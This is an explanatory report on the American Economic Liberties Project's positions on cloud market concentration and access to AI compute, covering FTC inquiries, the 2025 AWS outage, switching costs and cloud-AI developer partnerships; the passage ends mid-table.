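# The American Economic Liberties Project on cloud computing concentration and AI compute

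## What is the American Economic Liberties Project, and why does it care who rents out computing power?

The American Economic Liberties Project (AELP, or Economic Liberties) is a non-profit advocacy group in Washington that campaigns against monopoly power across the US economy, including in health care, meat packing and technology. One of its concerns is cloud computing, the business of renting out time on computers in data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest cloud businesses. Many companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models need far more processing power, or compute, than they own, so whoever rents it out has some say over who gets to build AI and on what terms. People disagree about how much say that is, and AELP approaches the question with a definite theory of what is wrong with concentrated power.

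### The organisation

AELP launched in February 2020 under Sarah Miller, a former Treasury Department aide. Miller had been deputy director of the Open Markets Institute, an older antitrust research group. The institute's director, Barry Lynn, said in *Open Markets Congratulates American Economic Liberties Project on Its Launch* that it had supported the new group's development. The two are separate organisations, though, so a paper by one does not represent the other's position.

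Miller thought people were already listening to the argument about concentrated power. In a 2020 New York Times profile, reprinted as The Irish Times' *Washington lobbyist leading the push to break up corporate monopolies*, she said the movement now needed "regulatory and policy responses to specific problems". The American Economic Liberties Project similarly describes its purpose as turning the movement's intellectual victories into policy. In the mission statement included in *Economic Liberties Board of Directors Names Nidhi Hegde Executive Director* (2025), AELP says it wants businesses to succeed on merit. It also wants wealth to be spread widely enough "to support equitable political power", a broader goal than most people would expect of an antitrust group.

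Miller stepped down as executive director in March 2023. Faiz Shakir, a political adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, filled in until January 2024. Nidhi Hegde, who had helped set up AELP, then took over as interim director. She became permanent director in January 2025 and still held the post in August 2026. As of May 2026, the board consisted of Miller, Ronald Newman, Shaoul Sussman and the law professor Zephyr Teachout. Matt Stoller, author of a history of American monopoly politics, directs research.

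Several of these people have also worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust and consumer protection law. Miller was chief of staff there under Lina Khan. Alvaro Bedoya, an FTC commissioner from 2022 to 2025, is now a senior adviser at AELP, and Hannah Garden-Monheit, who ran the FTC's policy planning office, is a senior fellow. These ties give AELP close knowledge of the agency, but they also mean that agreement between AELP and the FTC of those years is not wholly independent evidence.

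AELP says it takes no money from corporations and is funded by grants and gifts from foundations and individuals. ProPublica's *American Economic Liberties Project*, a compilation of the group's tax filings, lists 2024 revenue of $4.53 million, 98% of it from contributions, and spending of $3.67 million. In 2020 the group spent $1.41 million, against a planned $3 million. AELP has grown since then but is still tiny next to the companies it criticises. At its latest pace, Amazon's cloud business takes in as much as AELP's 2024 revenue about every thirteen minutes.

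AELP's donors are only partly on record. Grantable's *American Economic Liberties Project*, which also draws on tax filings, counts $9.0 million from 20 grantmakers between 2020 and 2024, led by the Sandler Foundation ($2.75 million), the Hewlett Foundation ($1.25 million) and Omidyar Network Fund ($845,500). AELP reported about $16.6 million in contributions over those five years, so a little under half has no named donor in that count. The rule against corporate money still allows money from technology fortunes, since the Omidyar Network is linked to eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The Hewlett Foundation's *American Economic Liberties Project* (2024) lists a grant of $800,000 for general operations, and the Ford Foundation's *Core support for an initiative focused on the intersection of labor, technology* (2025) lists one of $625,000. The Ford grant, which also covers consumer and antitrust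 protections, comes closest to the subject of cloud computing, but none of these funders earmarked money for the cloud.

AELP spends the money on research, press work, coalition letters and state campaigns, and it moves quickly from one industry to the next. On 17 November 2026 alone, it praised a California lawsuit against OpenAI, published a memo against utility mergers as Virginia opened hearings on one, and released a report on video game companies timed for the launch of Grand Theft Auto VI. A month earlier, AELP and four partner groups gave Maine's next governor a list of ways to lower energy costs. In July, AELP backed a bill to extend California's antitrust law to monopolisation by a single firm.

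The joint letters go back to the group's first months. In May 2020, AELP publicised one in which 27 organisations urged Congress to pass the Pandemic Anti-Monopoly Act. A signature on such a letter shows that a group accepts the text, but not who came up with the argument. This matters for cloud computing, where AELP has often worked alongside other groups.

Cloud computing is a small part of this work. The projects that AELP featured on its home page in August 2026 dealt with health care conglomerates, personalised pricing, utility profits, home building and concert tickets. The items closest to cloud computing were a tracker of six antitrust cases against the big technology companies and a March event on utility costs and data centres.

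### Two ideas of what antitrust is for

US courts mostly judge antitrust cases by the consumer welfare standard, under which a judge asks whether a merger or business practice leaves buyers worse off through higher prices, lower output, poorer quality or less innovation. A company can therefore be very large without breaking antitrust law, as long as its customers aren't worse off.

The name comes from Robert Bork's book *The Antitrust Paradox*, but Hovenkamp (2019) points out in *Is Antitrust's Consumer Welfare Principle Imperiled?* that Bork used it differently from most people today. Bork added together the gains of consumers and producers. A merger that costs customers $10 million and brings the merging firms $15 million would pass his test but fail the modern one, which is based on the effect on customers.

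AELP wrote at the start of *Confronting America's Concentration Crisis* (2020) that "the way policymakers structure markets shapes how wealth and power move through society", and argued that concentration builds unequal and abusive outcomes into most markets. Its *Ledger of Harms* opens with a line attributed to the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, which says that a country can have democracy or great wealth in a few hands, but not both. The anti-monopoly movement is also called "neo-Brandeisian" after him. AELP (2024) argues that policymakers went wrong in the 1970s, when they gave up a traditional American suspicion of concentrated power. It regards the concentration that followed as a policy choice, which policy could also undo.

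Suppose a cloud provider cuts its prices every year and keeps improving its service, while thousands of smaller companies come to depend on it. Someone applying the consumer welfare standard would struggle to find a harm, but an anti-monopolist would consider the dependence itself a harm, even if the provider never abused it. The provider could cut a customer off, favour its own products over that customer's, or use its wealth to gain influence in Washington, and its customers would have little recourse.

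Economists define market power as the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing too many customers. According to *Finding Common Ground Among Antitrust Reformers* (2022), an article in the Antitrust Law Journal, neo-Brandeisians treat market power as a by-product of concentration that needs no separate analysis. A high combined market share is therefore a large part of the case for AELP's side, while a mainstream economist would treat the same evidence as a reason to investigate.

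Judges have long accepted the mainstream position, which Hovenkamp (2026) describes as one in which protecting competition is antitrust's only goal, so an anti-monopoly group that goes to court usually has to put its complaint in those terms. Defenders of the consumer standard also ask what a judge should do when political goals conflict, for instance when breaking up a company would help small rivals but raise prices for everyone else. That worry has some force, because AELP's theory is more useful for identifying who holds power than for deciding how much is too much. Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, raised more practical objections in the 2020 profile of Miller. He argued that the evidence of a general decline in competition is overstated and that breaking up existing companies isn't "terribly feasible from a legal perspective". Miller disagreed and pointed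 to meat processing, baby formula and pacemakers.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. When US agencies drafted new merger guidelines, one group of mainstream economists asked them to define market power by price, output and innovation, but counted harm to suppliers and workers as well as to buyers. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Antitrust Enforcement in the Crosshairs* criticized this as the consumer welfare standard extended to more trading partners. Both camps can object if a cloud provider overcharges an AI start-up for renting its computers, because the start-up is a buyer.

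### What the cloud is made of

Cloud computing has four layers, and a company can compete in one while depending on a rival in the layer below. The bottom layer consists of chips, cables, buildings and a great deal of electricity. The second is rented infrastructure, where a customer hires one machine or several thousand by the hour and installs its own software. The third is developer platforms, where the provider manages the machines and offers ready-made tools, such as databases or a selection of AI models that a programmer can call on. The top layer consists of finished software and the AI models themselves.

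Amazon, Microsoft and Google are present in all of them. ICT Business' *Cloud Infrastructure Spending Hits $102.6 Billion in 3Q25* carries figures from the research firm Omdia, which described how each company offers its own models alongside other developers' on a single platform. The product names below are from late 2025.

| Layer | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Own data centres, Trainium chips | Own data centres, Maia chips | Own data centres, TPU chips |
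| Rented infrastructure | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Azure | Google Cloud |
| Developer platform for AI | Bedrock | Azure AI Foundry | Vertex AI |
| Models and finished software | Nova models | MAI models, Microsoft 365 | Gemini models, Workspace |

All three also buy chips from Nvidia, so even they depend on a powerful supplier at the bottom.

Renting chips can save an AI developer the large upfront expense of buying them. Suppose a start-up wants 4,000 AI chips for a 90-day training run. Prices change quickly, but for illustration, assume a chip costs $30,000 to buy or $3 an hour to rent. Buying the chips would cost $120 million, before the start-up paid for a building, a network, cooling or a connection to the power grid. Renting them for 8.64 million chip-hours would cost about $26 million, and the chips would be in a building that someone else had already put up.

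The start-up also can't collect its 4,000 chips from dozens of small hosts. During training, the chips split one calculation and constantly exchange results, so they normally need to sit close together on a very fast network. Few hosts have that many chips in one place.

Buying chips can be cheaper for a developer with steady work. At these prices, a chip costs as much as 10,000 hours of rent, or a little under 14 months of round-the-clock use. A company that expects to keep its chips busy for years has good reason to build its own data centre, if it can raise the money and get enough electricity. A start-up with one model to train usually can't, but it can go to a "neocloud", a firm such as CoreWeave, Lambda or Nebius that mostly rents out AI chips. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, expects neocloud revenue to approach $180 billion a year by 2030, Channel Dive reported.

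### How much of the market the three hold

Synergy also publishes the market shares that both sides of this argument tend to cite. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26% of worldwide enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure services, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Together they had 61% of the $168 billion spent that quarter. Alibaba and Oracle followed with 4% each.

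Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) defines the market as rented infrastructure, developer platforms and hosted private cloud, meaning machines that a provider runs for a single customer. It excludes finished software and the computers a company runs for its own use. In public cloud alone, where customers share the provider's facilities, the three held 67% of the market in the second quarter of 2026.

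Their combined share had risen slowly, from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 62% and then 63% in the next two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The 2026 figure is lower, but the real fall could be close to zero because Synergy rounds its numbers. The shift within the group is clearer, with Amazon losing three points in a year and Google gaining three. The market grew by 55% over that year, and Amazon's cloud sales still rose 39%.

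Other firms' estimates of cloud market share differ from Synergy's by about as much as the shares change in a year. For the third quarter of 2025, Omdia put AWS at 32% and Google at 11% in a Business Wire release, while Synergy put them at 29% and 13%.

Despite the 61% figure, the worldwide cloud market is only moderately concentrated by a measure antitrust agencies often use, which squares each company's share and adds up the results. Synergy's published shares for the third quarter of 2026 give about 1,360. Under the merger guidelines that US agencies issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. But the worldwide figure includes Alibaba and other Chinese providers that few American start-ups would consider, and a court would probably define the market more narrowly. The figure also mixes ordinary business computing, such as payroll systems and websites, with the large clusters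 of AI chips that a model developer needs.

The newest companies in the ranking are SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in 2026, with 3%, and the AI developer Anthropic, with 2%. Synergy presumably counts the sale of access to Anthropic's models as a platform service. If so, Anthropic takes market share from Amazon and Google, which also rent it much of its computing power.

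## What has AELP itself said and asked for?

AELP has published little about cloud computing under its own name, and most of that concerns Amazon rather than AI. Its fullest account appears to be part of a July 2020 paper, published more than two years before ChatGPT was released. AELP later argued, in a letter it signed with other groups, that computing costs give large technology companies an advantage in AI.

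### The 2020 paper on Amazon

AELP's paper *Understanding Amazon*, by Stoller, Garofalo and Webb, describes the company as a gatekeeper that makes other businesses dependent on it and then exploits their dependence. Most of the paper is about online retail, but a short section covers AWS and puts its share of the cloud market at roughly 40%.

AELP accepted that cloud providers compete for customers. It objected that a customer who has already chosen AWS finds it costly to leave, which gives Amazon power over that customer however strong the competition for new customers is. AELP also thought it risky for so many companies to rely on one provider. In 2017, one AWS worker's typing error took down websites across the country.

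AWS also earned about half of Amazon's operating income, and Stoller and colleagues argued that Amazon could use this money to sell other things below cost. US courts expect plaintiffs in predatory pricing cases to show that the seller can later recover its losses by raising prices. A company with a very profitable cloud business may never need to do so, so the three wanted to abolish that test. But their evidence that AWS was actually subsidising Amazon's shop was thin. They cited a Deutsche Bank note that relied on comments by one of Amazon's retail rivals.

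Their last complaint was about open-source software, which developers let anyone use and modify for free. Stoller and colleagues wrote that Amazon could see which programs were popular on AWS, copy them and charge for its own version. An executive at MariaDB, the open-source database company, estimated that Amazon earned five times more from its version than MariaDB earned from any of its businesses. Open-source licences generally allow such copying, so the objection is to Amazon's advantage in selling the copy.

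The paper's main remedy was structural separation, in which policymakers would forbid a platform to sell products that compete with those of other businesses on any marketplace whose rules it controls. Stoller and colleagues said this "could potentially impact" AWS, along with nine other parts of Amazon, but did not explain where they would draw the line within a cloud business. AWS might have to stop selling its own databases, for example, or Amazon might have to sell AWS. They also wanted to limit what platforms can do with their business customers' data and to revive the essential facilities doctrine, under which the owner of an indispensable service must offer it to rivals on equal terms.

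AELP repeated some of this in *Courage to Learn*, an undated web page about Amazon that cites a congressional report from October 2020. The page describes Amazon as dominant in cloud computing, with three times the share of its closest competitor. That comparison is badly out of date, since Microsoft is now only a few points behind. AELP recommended breaking up Amazon, banning self-preferencing and requiring interoperability, but again for the company as a whole.

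### The FTC's 2023 inquiry

In March 2023, FTC staff opened a docket, FTC-2023-0028, for public comments on cloud computing. The *Solicitation for Public Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers* contained 20 questions, half about market power and half about security. Staff asked whether customers could negotiate their contracts, what it cost to switch providers or use several at once, and how providers' use of open-source software affected competition. They also asked one question about AI, which was whether AI products depended on the cloud where developers had built them or could run on any cloud.

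The FTC also held a panel on 11 May. Lina Khan, then its chair, said that only a handful of companies could provide this infrastructure. She cited the cost of building data centres and the danger that one provider's failure would disable a large part of the economy. None of the five panellists came from AELP. One, the technology executive Abby Kearns, said that the market was growing every year and that more and more organisations were using several clouds. Another, the economist Frederic Jenny, was more concerned with the state of competition, and disclosed that a trade association of European cloud providers had commissioned his report on it.

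A search of the docket turned up no comment from AELP, alone or joint.

The FTC received 102 comments, most of which dealt with competition. Its staff picked out three practices that commenters mentioned most often:

- **Software licensing.** Some providers also sell business software, and commenters said that licence terms made it hard to run that software on a competitor's cloud.
- **Egress fees.** Customers pay to move their data out of some clouds, which could discourage them from switching or from using two providers.
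- **Minimum spending.** A provider gives a discount to a customer who commits to spend a certain amount. A company that has promised to spend $10 million a year with one provider has little reason to try a better database from another.

On AI, some commenters worried about cloud credits, a form of investment that a start-up can spend only on the investor's cloud. Others warned about outages. Panellists and commenters also pointed out that a cloud provider can offer better security than a small company could manage by itself.

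These were complaints, and FTC staff did not rule on whether they were justified. Many came from companies with something to gain. Competitors know which contract terms cause problems, but they also want each other's customers. Axios' *FTC wades into the cloud computing wars* (2023) described Google attacking Microsoft's licences and Oracle accusing AWS of "charging irrationally high rates to leave". AWS replied that competition was bringing better products and lower prices.

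### AI infrastructure and "quasi-mergers"

As far as its record shows, AELP first took a position on AI infrastructure on 4 December 2023, when it joined the Tech Oversight Project and nine other groups in writing to Lael Brainard, director of the White House's National Economic Council. The groups thought President Biden's recent executive order on AI did too little about competition.

They argued that AI infrastructure is so expensive to run that the largest technology companies start with "a built-in advantage". They also objected to takeovers of AI start-ups and to minority stakes in them, citing Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic. In their view, a company that already has data centres can use such deals to gain influence over developers that might have become its competitors.

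The two-page letter gives no figures for the cost of infrastructure. Its one statistic, that five companies had bought 73 AI start-ups by May 2023, includes purchases by Apple and Meta, which don't rent out cloud computing on a large scale. The word "cloud" doesn't appear in the letter. The groups asked for public investment in infrastructure and support for open-source software. They also wanted the White House to explore structural separation, non-discrimination rules and public options, meaning services the government would provide itself.

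Seven weeks later, AELP commented in its own name, after the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In *FTC Hones in on Big Tech's Quasi-Mergers with AI Firms* (2024), AELP's research director, Matt Stoller, welcomed the study. He said the large companies "know they can't buy the top AI companies", so they were "finding ways of exerting influence without formally calling it an acquisition", and he wanted enforcers to step in.

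"Quasi-merger" is a useful label for a real problem. If an investor can steer a developer's decisions with a 20% stake, the effect on competition could resemble that of a takeover. But using the label presumes that the investor has this influence, and an investor can hold a large stake and still have little say. Details of board seats, vetoes, exclusive contracts and the developer's alternative suppliers would help show how much influence the investor has. Stoller discusses none of these in his three-sentence statement. He also doesn't mention cloud computing, although the three investors in question rent out computing power. The FTC later reported on the terms of these partnerships.

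Congress then took up a bill on competition in the Pentagon's purchases of AI and cloud services. Senator Warren's office named four endorsers in 2024 (Senator Warren's office, 2024) and two when sponsors reintroduced the bill (Senator Warren's office, 2025). Both lists included the Open Markets Institute, but neither included AELP. The bill therefore shouldn't be treated as AELP's proposal, though AELP's absence from the lists doesn't show that it opposed the bill.

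### The October 2025 outage

AELP's next joint letter followed an AWS outage on the night of 19 October 2025. The database service DynamoDB stopped working in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) called AWS's most popular region. Customers use DynamoDB directly, and so do many of Amazon's other cloud services.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the automated system that keeps DynamoDB's internet addresses up to date. One program draws up new lists of addresses, and three others independently put them into use, so that a fault in one won't stop the rest. That night, one of the three ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was current, but by the time it installed that list, another program had already installed a newer one, which it overwrote. The other program then ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old list,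 which was now the one in use. This left DynamoDB with no addresses, and the system couldn't repair itself.

Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours. By then, the system that starts new virtual machines, which relies on DynamoDB, had lost track of the servers it managed. As it worked through the backlog, it became overloaded, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. Machines already running kept running, but customers couldn't reliably start new ones until the following afternoon.

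The outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, according to AWS. Amazon reported all services back to normal about 40 minutes later, which is why most news reports say 15 hours. Cath and Le (2025), in *Amazon Cloud Outage Reveals Democratic Deficit in Relying on Big Tech*, listed Snapchat, Signal, Fortnite, Lloyds Bank and several British government services among those affected. A photograph in Riddle and O'Brien (2025), *The reality is it's all very concentrated*, shows that Starbucks customers couldn't order from their phones.

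AELP and fourteen other groups, including Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project, then wrote to Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, according to Demand Progress Education Fund's *Cloudflare Outage Shows How Monopoly Power Threatens the Internet* (2025). They asked for a "market structure review" of the leading cloud providers to find out whether dominance and anti-competitive conduct were making whole industries fragile. Common Dreams' *Cloudflare Outage Ruin Your Morning?* (2025) quotes their request that the FTC also examine how far banks, telecoms companies and government services depend on any single provider. After the review, they wanted "robust agency action", particularly to diversify the industry.

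### Are the large clouds fragile?

Several engineers thought the critics were wrong about this. In CyberScoop's *With each cloud outage, calls for government action grow louder*, the network security researcher Nicholas Weaver wrote that six hours of downtime every two years or more was close to perfect, and put it at 99.99% uptime. An adviser to the large providers added that AWS, unlike an ordinary company, can't shut its data centres for maintenance early on a Sunday. Few organisations could build anything comparable and stay profitable.

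Weaver's arithmetic is a little generous, since two years contain 17,520 hours and 99.99% uptime would allow less than two hours of failure. He also left out two failures in the same region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* describes almost seven hours of errors there in July 2024, and AWS (2021) reported another failure in December 2021.

| What counts as downtime over two years | Hours | Uptime |
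|---|---|---|
| Weaver's figure | 6 | 99.97% |
| DynamoDB's failure in October 2025 | 2.9 | 99.98% |
| The whole October 2025 event | 14.5 | 99.92% |
| That event and the July 2024 errors | 21.4 | 99.88% |

The last two rows understate AWS's reliability, because many services worked for much of that time and other regions mostly kept running. Even 99.88% would satisfy many companies that run their own servers. The engineers are probably right about the reliability of a single customer's service.

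The groups were instead worried about many services failing at once. Suppose a shop can take payments through either of two companies, and each is down 0.1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about half a minute a year. If both run in the same AWS region and fail only when it does, the shop will be unable to take payments for almost nine hours a year. Each company is as reliable as before, but the second no longer works as a backup. Benjamin Lee, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told CyberScoop that renting from a large provider is much more efficient but has also created, to some extent, a single point of failure.

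It is much less clear that market dominance caused the fragility. A smaller provider could have written the same faulty program, and separating AWS from Amazon's retail business, as AELP proposed in 2020, would not move any customers out of Northern Virginia. Customers can also partly protect themselves without leaving AWS. Those who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still reach the copies during the outage. That protection has limits, because some customers in other regions couldn't sign in to AWS or run certain database queries.

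The case for the FTC's involvement is stronger on incentives. Coyer and Alafriz (2025), in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks*, reported that smaller firms have little power to negotiate better safeguards with a provider like AWS, and that cyber insurance often starts to pay only after a waiting period. If AWS doesn't bear most of the losses from its outages, it may spend too little on preventing them. ProMarket also described this incentive problem and a disagreement over how to address it, in which one side trusts competition to make providers improve. Competition can do that only if customers can leave, so AELP's older complaint about lock-in also bears on the reliability dispute.

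Microsoft's Azure went down on 29 October, and a third failure followed on 18 November, when a fault at Cloudflare, which protects about a fifth of all websites, knocked out ChatGPT, X and Zoom. Cloudflare isn't one of the three large cloud providers, so an FTC review confined to those three would not have covered it, but the outage fits the groups' broader worry about dependence on a few companies. Public Citizen responded by calling for interoperability and open markets, though it spoke only for itself, not for the coalition.

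### Data centres

AELP's recent work has focused more on data centres than on the cloud business they support. In *New Brief Offers Roadmap for States to Fight Back* (2025), published a few weeks after the AWS outage, AELP attacked the secret deals through which technology companies obtain tax breaks for data centres. It wanted states to ban non-disclosure agreements, cap or end the subsidies, hold public hearings and make companies disclose their energy and water use. It counted 32 states with open-ended tax breaks for data centres.

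AELP said that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would spend more than $320 billion on infrastructure in 2025, and that much of the money would come from public subsidies. The four deals it listed as examples total about $9.4 billion and date from 2007 to 2024, so they fall far short of supporting that claim. AELP's argument about secrecy is stronger, because residents can't judge whether a tax break is worthwhile if the company keeps its electricity and water use confidential.

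AELP commented on AI in December 2025, but only to defend state AI laws against an executive order from President Trump. *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025) doesn't mention the cloud or access to computing power. Harper, Solomon and Berenbroick (2026) don't discuss cloud concentration in the July 2026 *Monthly Monopoly Digest* either. They reported Senator Warren's proposal for a tax on data centres and Senator Sanders's for a 50% public stake in large AI companies, without endorsing either.

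Later that month, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state permits for new large data centres, the first statewide measure of its kind. In *Economic Liberties Applauds New York State Data Center Moratorium* (2026), Pat Garofalo, AELP's director of state and local policy, called the pause an essential step and said that AI companies should pay for the infrastructure they need. AELP also warned that if the AI boom turned out to be a bubble, communities could be stuck with facilities they had spent millions subsidising.

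This campaign may conflict with AELP's concern about concentrated power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already have data centres across the country, while a new competitor has to build or lease its own. A long pause in enough states would make computing power scarcer and the existing facilities more valuable. This effect is probably small for now, because New York's pause is temporary and covers one state, but AELP doesn't address it in its statement.

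## Do three companies control access to AI compute?

A gatekeeper is a company whose terms others have to accept to reach a market or get something they need. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 61% of the cloud market. Whether that makes them gatekeepers depends on whether customers can leave when the terms get worse, and whether a company that wants to build AI models can get enough computing power without giving one of the three a say in its business.

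### What keeps customers from leaving

Egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud, are probably the best-known obstacle, but they may matter less to AI developers than their reputation suggests. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, roughly 60 terabytes of text. Moving all of it would cost about $3,000 at an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte, while training a leading model cost close to $1 billion in 2024.

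A customer that uses two clouds at once and moves 100 terabytes between them every day would pay $5,000 a day in fees at the same price, or $1.8 million a year. In early 2024, all three providers said they would waive the fees for customers who leave altogether, but that doesn't help customers who want to split their work between clouds.

Minimum-spend contracts can be a much bigger obstacle. Suppose a start-up still has to spend $12 million under its contract with one provider, and a competitor offers the same machines for $9 million. If the start-up switches, it pays the $9 million and still owes the $12 million. The competitor would have to give its service away to match the cost of staying. A developer that grows quickly can meet its minimum and buy the rest of its compute elsewhere, unless its contract forbids that.

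Software licences can make a rival cloud more expensive even when its machines cost the same. If a machine costs $100 a month on any cloud, but the Microsoft software on it costs $20 on Azure and $80 elsewhere, a competitor would have to cut its machine price to $40 to match Azure's total of $120. AI developers mostly train models on Linux, which is free, so this affects them less than a bank or hospital that runs on Windows.

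Amazon offers generative AI start-ups $300,000 in cloud credits, three times what it offers others, according to *‘Big Cloud’ is Building Power via Pervasive Investments* (Kim and Widder, 2025). At $3 per chip-hour, that would pay for only about 1% of a 90-day training run on 4,000 chips. But it can pay for months of early work, during which the start-up's engineers build their product around Amazon's databases and tools. When the credits run out, the start-up has to pay the normal price or rewrite its software. An economist could fairly answer that credits are a form of competition, in which providers pay customers upfront for business they expect to keep. The customer loses only if it later overpays by more than the credits were worth.

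Chips also make it technically harder to switch clouds. Programs written with Nvidia's CUDA software run only on Nvidia chips, and Amazon's equivalent software works only with Amazon's chips, which developers can rent but not buy. Moving between clouds can be slow even when the type of chip stays the same. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, and a note in its public code suggests it was still moving them 17 months later.

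### The Microsoft investigation

The FTC is investigating one of these practices, software licensing, at Microsoft. It opened the case after more than a year of informal interviews with competitors and business partners, according to Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024). Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, personally approved the demand for documents, and her successor, Andrew Ferguson, inherited the case (Fortune, 2025).

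Ferguson has continued the FTC's investigation of Microsoft. In early 2026, the agency sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). Investigators wanted evidence that Microsoft makes Windows, Office and other products harder to use on competing clouds, partly through licensing rules it introduced in 2019. They also asked about its bundling of AI and security software into Windows and Office.

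Microsoft has since loosened some of the rules, particularly for smaller European cloud providers. It also says some products don't work fully on other clouds because the underlying technology differs. That may be true of particular features, but it wouldn't explain a higher price for the same software.

US technology leaders said in a survey that they were choosing Azure mainly to avoid fees (Woollacott, 2026, *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties rather than by*). The reasons people give in a survey are weaker evidence than what they do when the fees change. The UK's competition regulator is also concerned that Microsoft makes switching too difficult (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*).

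The FTC had made no final decision by February 2026, and the investigation was still open when Feiner wrote *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* later that year. The outcome may also depend on the White House because, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the president as the Justice Department is.

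### The FTC's study of three partnerships

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the best public evidence on how cloud providers deal with AI developers. It draws on contracts, strategy papers and internal analyses that Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic supplied until September 2024. FTC staff combined or blacked out confidential details, so they often wrote that "at least one" partnership contained a term without naming the partnership. They didn't collect evidence from other companies or judge whether anyone had broken the law.

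The sums below come from public reports that FTC staff compiled.

| Partnership | Investment | Cloud spending the developer promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. The Amazon figure leaves out any spending promise attached to Amazon's second investment of $4 billion.

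FTC staff called this arrangement circular spending. Suppose a provider invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the provider's cloud. If the provider spends 60 cents on machines and electricity for every dollar of cloud sales, it has in effect paid $2.4 billion for $4 billion of shares. An investor without a cloud business can't get that discount. One provider said publicly that separate teams had negotiated its investment and the spending commitment. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one provider listed a large cloud commitment as its first reason for a partnership.

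The investors also received shares and part of the developers' revenue. Their rights over decisions varied more. At least one provider was entitled to advance notice of important decisions, and Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. One contract effectively stopped a developer from releasing a model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud.

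Several providers also learned a great deal about their competitors. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. Another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" that would show what infrastructure AI developers would need. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. All three providers sell AI models, so this information could help them compete with the developers they had invested in.

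The documents also contain some evidence about developers outside the partnerships. In 2023, one provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing power but couldn't sign long contracts. A provider complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. Both remarks are consistent with an ordinary shortage, and neither shows that a provider shut out start-ups to protect its partner. FTC staff didn't know whether supply had since improved.

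All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report, according to an FTC press release, but Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented from the section on the partnerships' possible effects on competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick study of three deals couldn't support broad conclusions. He told readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He had a point, since staff wrote that measuring the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their work.

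However, the dissenters didn't dispute the description of the contracts. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that it "leaves no doubt" about the significant roles the three companies play in shaping AI markets. Ferguson also wanted the FTC to keep large technology companies from blunting a competitive threat by controlling AI developers, a worry close to AELP's. Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* was more dismissive, saying the study contained no disturbing findings.

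### Were these deals quasi-mergers?

The contracts support Stoller's claim that large companies were gaining influence over AI developers without buying them. The contracts affected where developers bought computing power, when they could release models and what their investors knew about them. The published findings contain much less evidence that an investor chose a developer's research, prices or staff, as an owner could. FTC staff also noted that the companies had used their rights to varying degrees.

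A merger also usually ends competition between the two companies, and there are signs that cloud providers' investments in AI developers partly did the same. Executives at one provider agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. Separately, Bloomberg reported that the FTC's questions to Microsoft reflected a concern that the company had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI. If Microsoft did so, customers may have lost a competing supplier, much as they would in a takeover. But Microsoft has since released its own MAI models, so any loss may have been temporary.

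The term "quasi-merger" therefore fits Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI in 2023 better than Anthropic's relationship with its investors. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and, of the three companies, by far its largest investor. Anthropic had two investors that competed with each other and reportedly had no voting rights.

### Thousands of smaller investments

The FTC looked only at the largest deals. Kim and Widder used Crunchbase, a database of start-up funding, to study all the investments that Amazon, Microsoft and Google made, including those outside AI. The three companies took part in funding rounds worth $250 billion in total. That figure includes money from other investors, so it overstates what the three invested themselves.

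| | The three cloud companies | Apple, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with no other investor | 53–57% | 34% on average |
| Deals they led | 66–70% | 44% on average |
| Investments outside the US | 2,968 | 80 |

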